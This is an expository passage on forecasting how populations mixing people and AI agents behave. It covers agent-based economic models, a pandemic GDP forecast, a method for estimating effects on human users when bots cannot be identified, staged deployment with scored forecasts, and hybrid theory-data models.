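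The size of the gain is uncertain because Wiese and colleagues scored the agent-based models by computing the error of each of 1,000 runs separately and taking the median. On average, the squared error of a single run is the squared error of the mean forecast plus the variance of the runs, so making a model's runs too alike can improve its score. A proper scoring rule would penalise that. Their other comparison scores the whole distribution by measuring how probable the real data were under each agent-based model. About 65 per cent of these comparisons favoured the new model over the older one, a real but more modest advantage. Wiese and colleagues think their choice of prior probably made this test too hard on their model.

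### A shock outside past data

Most of these forecasts were for ordinary years, when fitted models should do well. The pandemic lockdowns of 2020 were a harder test, because decades of data contained nothing like them. Anton Pichler and colleagues at Oxford worked out which British industries would have to close and how many of their employees could work from home. Their model computed how missing supplies and lost customers in one industry would affect the others. They forecast that GDP in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019, and the official figure was about 22 per cent. The Bank of England's scenario implied a fall of nearly 30 per cent, and the median forecast from other institutions was about 17 per cent.

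The forecast covered one quarter in one country, so luck may have helped. The forecasters also knew that the lockdown was happening and only had to predict its consequences. But someone forecasting the effect of an announced fleet of automated cars is in much the same position. The example shows that a causal model can work where there is no trend to extend.

In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) report that their agent-based model of the euro area predicts, without any outside shock, the start of the recession that followed the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They calibrated the model without the later data, but they built it years after the crisis, when economists already knew which mechanisms had mattered. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

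All these economies consisted of people and the firms they ran, and the tests did not vary how much was automated. The tests are therefore only indirect evidence about mixed populations.

### Blind forecasts of mixed populations

A blind forecast, which researchers record before the data exist, would provide direct evidence. Shirado, Hou and Jung's successful predictions about stingy bots are a small example, but they covered only the direction of effects, in a game with known rules.

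The work on cruise control, German petrol stations and the flash crash does not include a numerical forecast for a particular road or market, published in advance and scored afterwards. Such a forecast would be far more convincing.

### When nobody knows which accounts are human

Scoring a forecast about the people on an online platform is difficult even after deployment, because the operator may not know which accounts are human. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to measure how a change to the platform affects its human users without identifying them.

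The method starts with a classifier that gives each account a probability of being human. The operator introduces the change for randomly chosen accounts and raises the proportion that receive it over time. She then sorts the accounts into groups that differ in their average probability of being human, q, and in how much of the change they received. For each group, the method fits

average outcome = δ_H q + δ_A(1 − q) + (τ_H q + τ_A(1 − q)) × w + feedback

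Here w is the proportion of the group that receives the change. The δs are the usual outcomes for humans (H) and AI accounts (A), and the τs are the direct effects of the change on each. The feedback term depends on how many accounts on the whole platform receive the change and on the platform's average outcome in the previous round. After fitting the numbers, the operator sets q to 1 and runs the equation forward twice, once with everyone receiving the change and once with nobody receiving it. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect on humans.

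Overman and colleagues tested this on a simulated dating site with 200 users, half of them bots. Some users saw a success story about a couple who had met on the site. On a scale from 0 to 4, the story raised people's engagement by 0.505 and lowered bots' engagement by 0.418, so the average over all accounts rose by only about 0.04. An operator who looked at that average would conclude the story had almost no effect.

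Without feedback, a group that is 20 per cent human would show an effect of 0.2 × 0.505 − 0.8 × 0.418 = −0.23, and one that is 80 per cent human would show +0.32. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.505 at 100 per cent human, although no group is entirely human. The full method also estimates the feedback. With a classifier of medium quality, its average error was 0.037, while five other methods all gave estimates near zero. In the final round, the best classifier did worse than the medium one, with an error of −0.159 compared with −0.061. Overman and colleagues explain that the mixtures vary less from group to group when the classifier separates people and bots more cleanly.

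The method depends on several assumptions. The classifier's probabilities must be right on average, which they were by design in the simulation, but it might misclassify a new generation of bots. Every account must be either human or automated for the whole experiment, which excludes people who let a program write some of their posts. The population must be large, and each account must have only a tiny influence on any other, so a few very well-connected accounts could make the estimate unreliable. The fitted equation also uses the same feedback strength for every group, whatever its mix of people and bots. Because the population stays the same throughout, the estimate applies only to today's automated share. An operator can use it to help check a forecast, but not to predict what would happen if that share doubled.

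### Raising the share in steps

If an operator can't test a high share of AI agents in advance, she can increase the share gradually, say from 1 per cent to 2, 5, 10 and 20. Before each step, the forecaster publishes probabilities for the results at the next share. The operator then measures the results, scores the forecast, and continues only if both are good enough. The results of each step serve as held-out data for testing the forecast, and are then used to improve the model.

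Each step of the deployment has to last until people and machines have adapted to it, which may take months. Estimating the risk of rare disasters takes even longer. A year without a crash is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a monthly crash risk as high as 22 per cent, because 0.78 to the twelfth power is about 0.05. A forecaster who gave crashes zero probability would have a perfect Brier score for that year.

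The most serious weakness of testing in stages is that it can miss a threshold. In the stag hunt, a straight-line forecast would have passed the tests at automated shares of 10, 20 and 30 per cent and then failed at 40. Many systems, though not all, recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, so an operator can sometimes get a warning by measuring how fast the population recovers. In traffic, for example, if a dip in speed shrinks by 5 per cent from car to car at one share, by 3 per cent at the next and by 1 per cent at the one after, dips will probably start to grow after a small further increase in the share.

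Going back a step may not undo the damage either, because people may have changed their habits by then. Smaller steps at least limit how far the operator overshoots.

Concentrating the agents in a few places is another way to limit the harm. If automated cars make up 1 per cent of the national fleet but 40 per cent of the cars in one town, the effects of a high share can be tested there, and any failure stays mostly local. Choosing the towns at random would also prevent the effects of the cars from being confused with those of good roads and dry weather, which can happen when companies choose where to start. This could work for roads, but hardly for a national share market, where everyone trades with everyone else.

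### Experiments with whole societies of agents

One proposal from AI safety research is to run much larger experiments before deployment, with societies of AI agents that resemble the intended ones as closely as possible. The reasoning is that AI's effect on society depends both on what each agent is like and on how agents interact with each other and everyone else, and that safety researchers have mostly studied individual agents. Experimenters could, for example, vary how readily a model refuses requests and see which setting works best with a given number of malicious users. They could also test whether changing only a minority of the agents is enough. Detailed simulations might reveal patterns that simpler theories miss, and theorists could then study those patterns more rigorously.

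The proposal lists several of its own limitations. Even with a lot of computing power, experimenters could try only a few of the possible starting conditions. They would need other AI systems to help interpret the results. More realistic experiments can also be more dangerous, because agents with internet access can do damage, as in the attack on Hugging Face. It is also uncertain how far results from short, simple experiments apply to a long, complicated deployment.

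A more basic objection is that simulations reflect their designers' assumptions. The dating site that Overman and colleagues simulated is an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played both the people and the bots, with instructions that described the people as optimistic and more motivated after reading a success story, and the bots as cynical and inclined to find positive posts naive. In the simulation, success stories then encouraged the people and put off the bots. This did no harm in their study, because they needed a population with a known effect to test their method, but it would have been circular as a forecast for a real dating site.

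Models written by hand make assumptions too, and experimenters who use the real agents at least don't have to guess the agents' policies. They can also repeat a simulation under many different assumptions about people and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them. This protects against mistakes in a particular prompt, but not against mistakes in the language model that simulates all the people.

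### Combining the two kinds of model

In 2021, Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues argued in *Nature* that social scientists too often treat explanation and prediction as separate aims. They classified studies by whether they estimate the effect of a particular factor or predict outcomes, and by whether they concern existing conditions or conditions that have changed or been deliberately altered. They found that few studies predict outcomes under changed conditions, an approach they called integrative modelling. Forecasting the behaviour of a mixed population is a problem of this kind. The forecaster needs to understand causes to predict what will change when the agents arrive, and needs to test her predictions on unseen data to measure their accuracy.

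Economists have an established way to combine the two. Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide generate artificial data from a theoretical model, add them to the real data, and fit a statistical model to both. Suppose 200 recorded drivers keep an average gap of 2.0 seconds behind automated cars, and a model of driver psychology predicts 1.7. If the modeller adds 100 artificial drivers generated from that model, the combined estimate is 1.9 seconds. As more real drivers are recorded, the theory has less influence on the estimate.

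According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, hybrids of this kind always outperformed purely theoretical DSGE models in the comparisons it summarises, which mostly cover the United States and the euro area. Those comparisons don't show that hybrids beat the best statistical models. In the mixed population, the recorded drivers all come from roads with a low automated share, so a forecast for p = 0.5 would depend much more on the theory. Withholding data from the higher shares when fitting the model is a good way to find out how much weight the theory deserves there.

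Another combination uses a language model for people's decisions and ordinary calibrated equations for the rest. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, simulated the pandemic in New York City with 8.4 million agents. Each agent decided whether to isolate at home and whether to work. Querying a language model for every agent at every step would have taken too long, so the researchers grouped the population into types of people. With 60 types and two decisions, for example, they would need only 120 different questions, each asked repeatedly. If 70 per cent of the model's replies for one type were "yes" to isolating, each agent of that type would isolate with a probability of 0.7.

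The agents' decisions affected the spread of the disease and unemployment through equations with three parameters, which Chopra and colleagues calibrated to real data on both. The next set of questions contained the simulated number of infections, not the recorded one, so errors could build up, as in any closed-loop simulation. Chopra and colleagues report that the types worked better than both simple fixed rules and separate language-model agents, which they could run only in smaller populations.

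The same approach could represent people who meet automated cars or trading programs. But the pandemic is a doubtful test of it, because the language model's training text probably contained many accounts of how New Yorkers behaved. Even if researchers keep data out of the calibration, they can't remove it from a language model that somebody else has already trained. A fairer test would use events that happened after the training text was collected.
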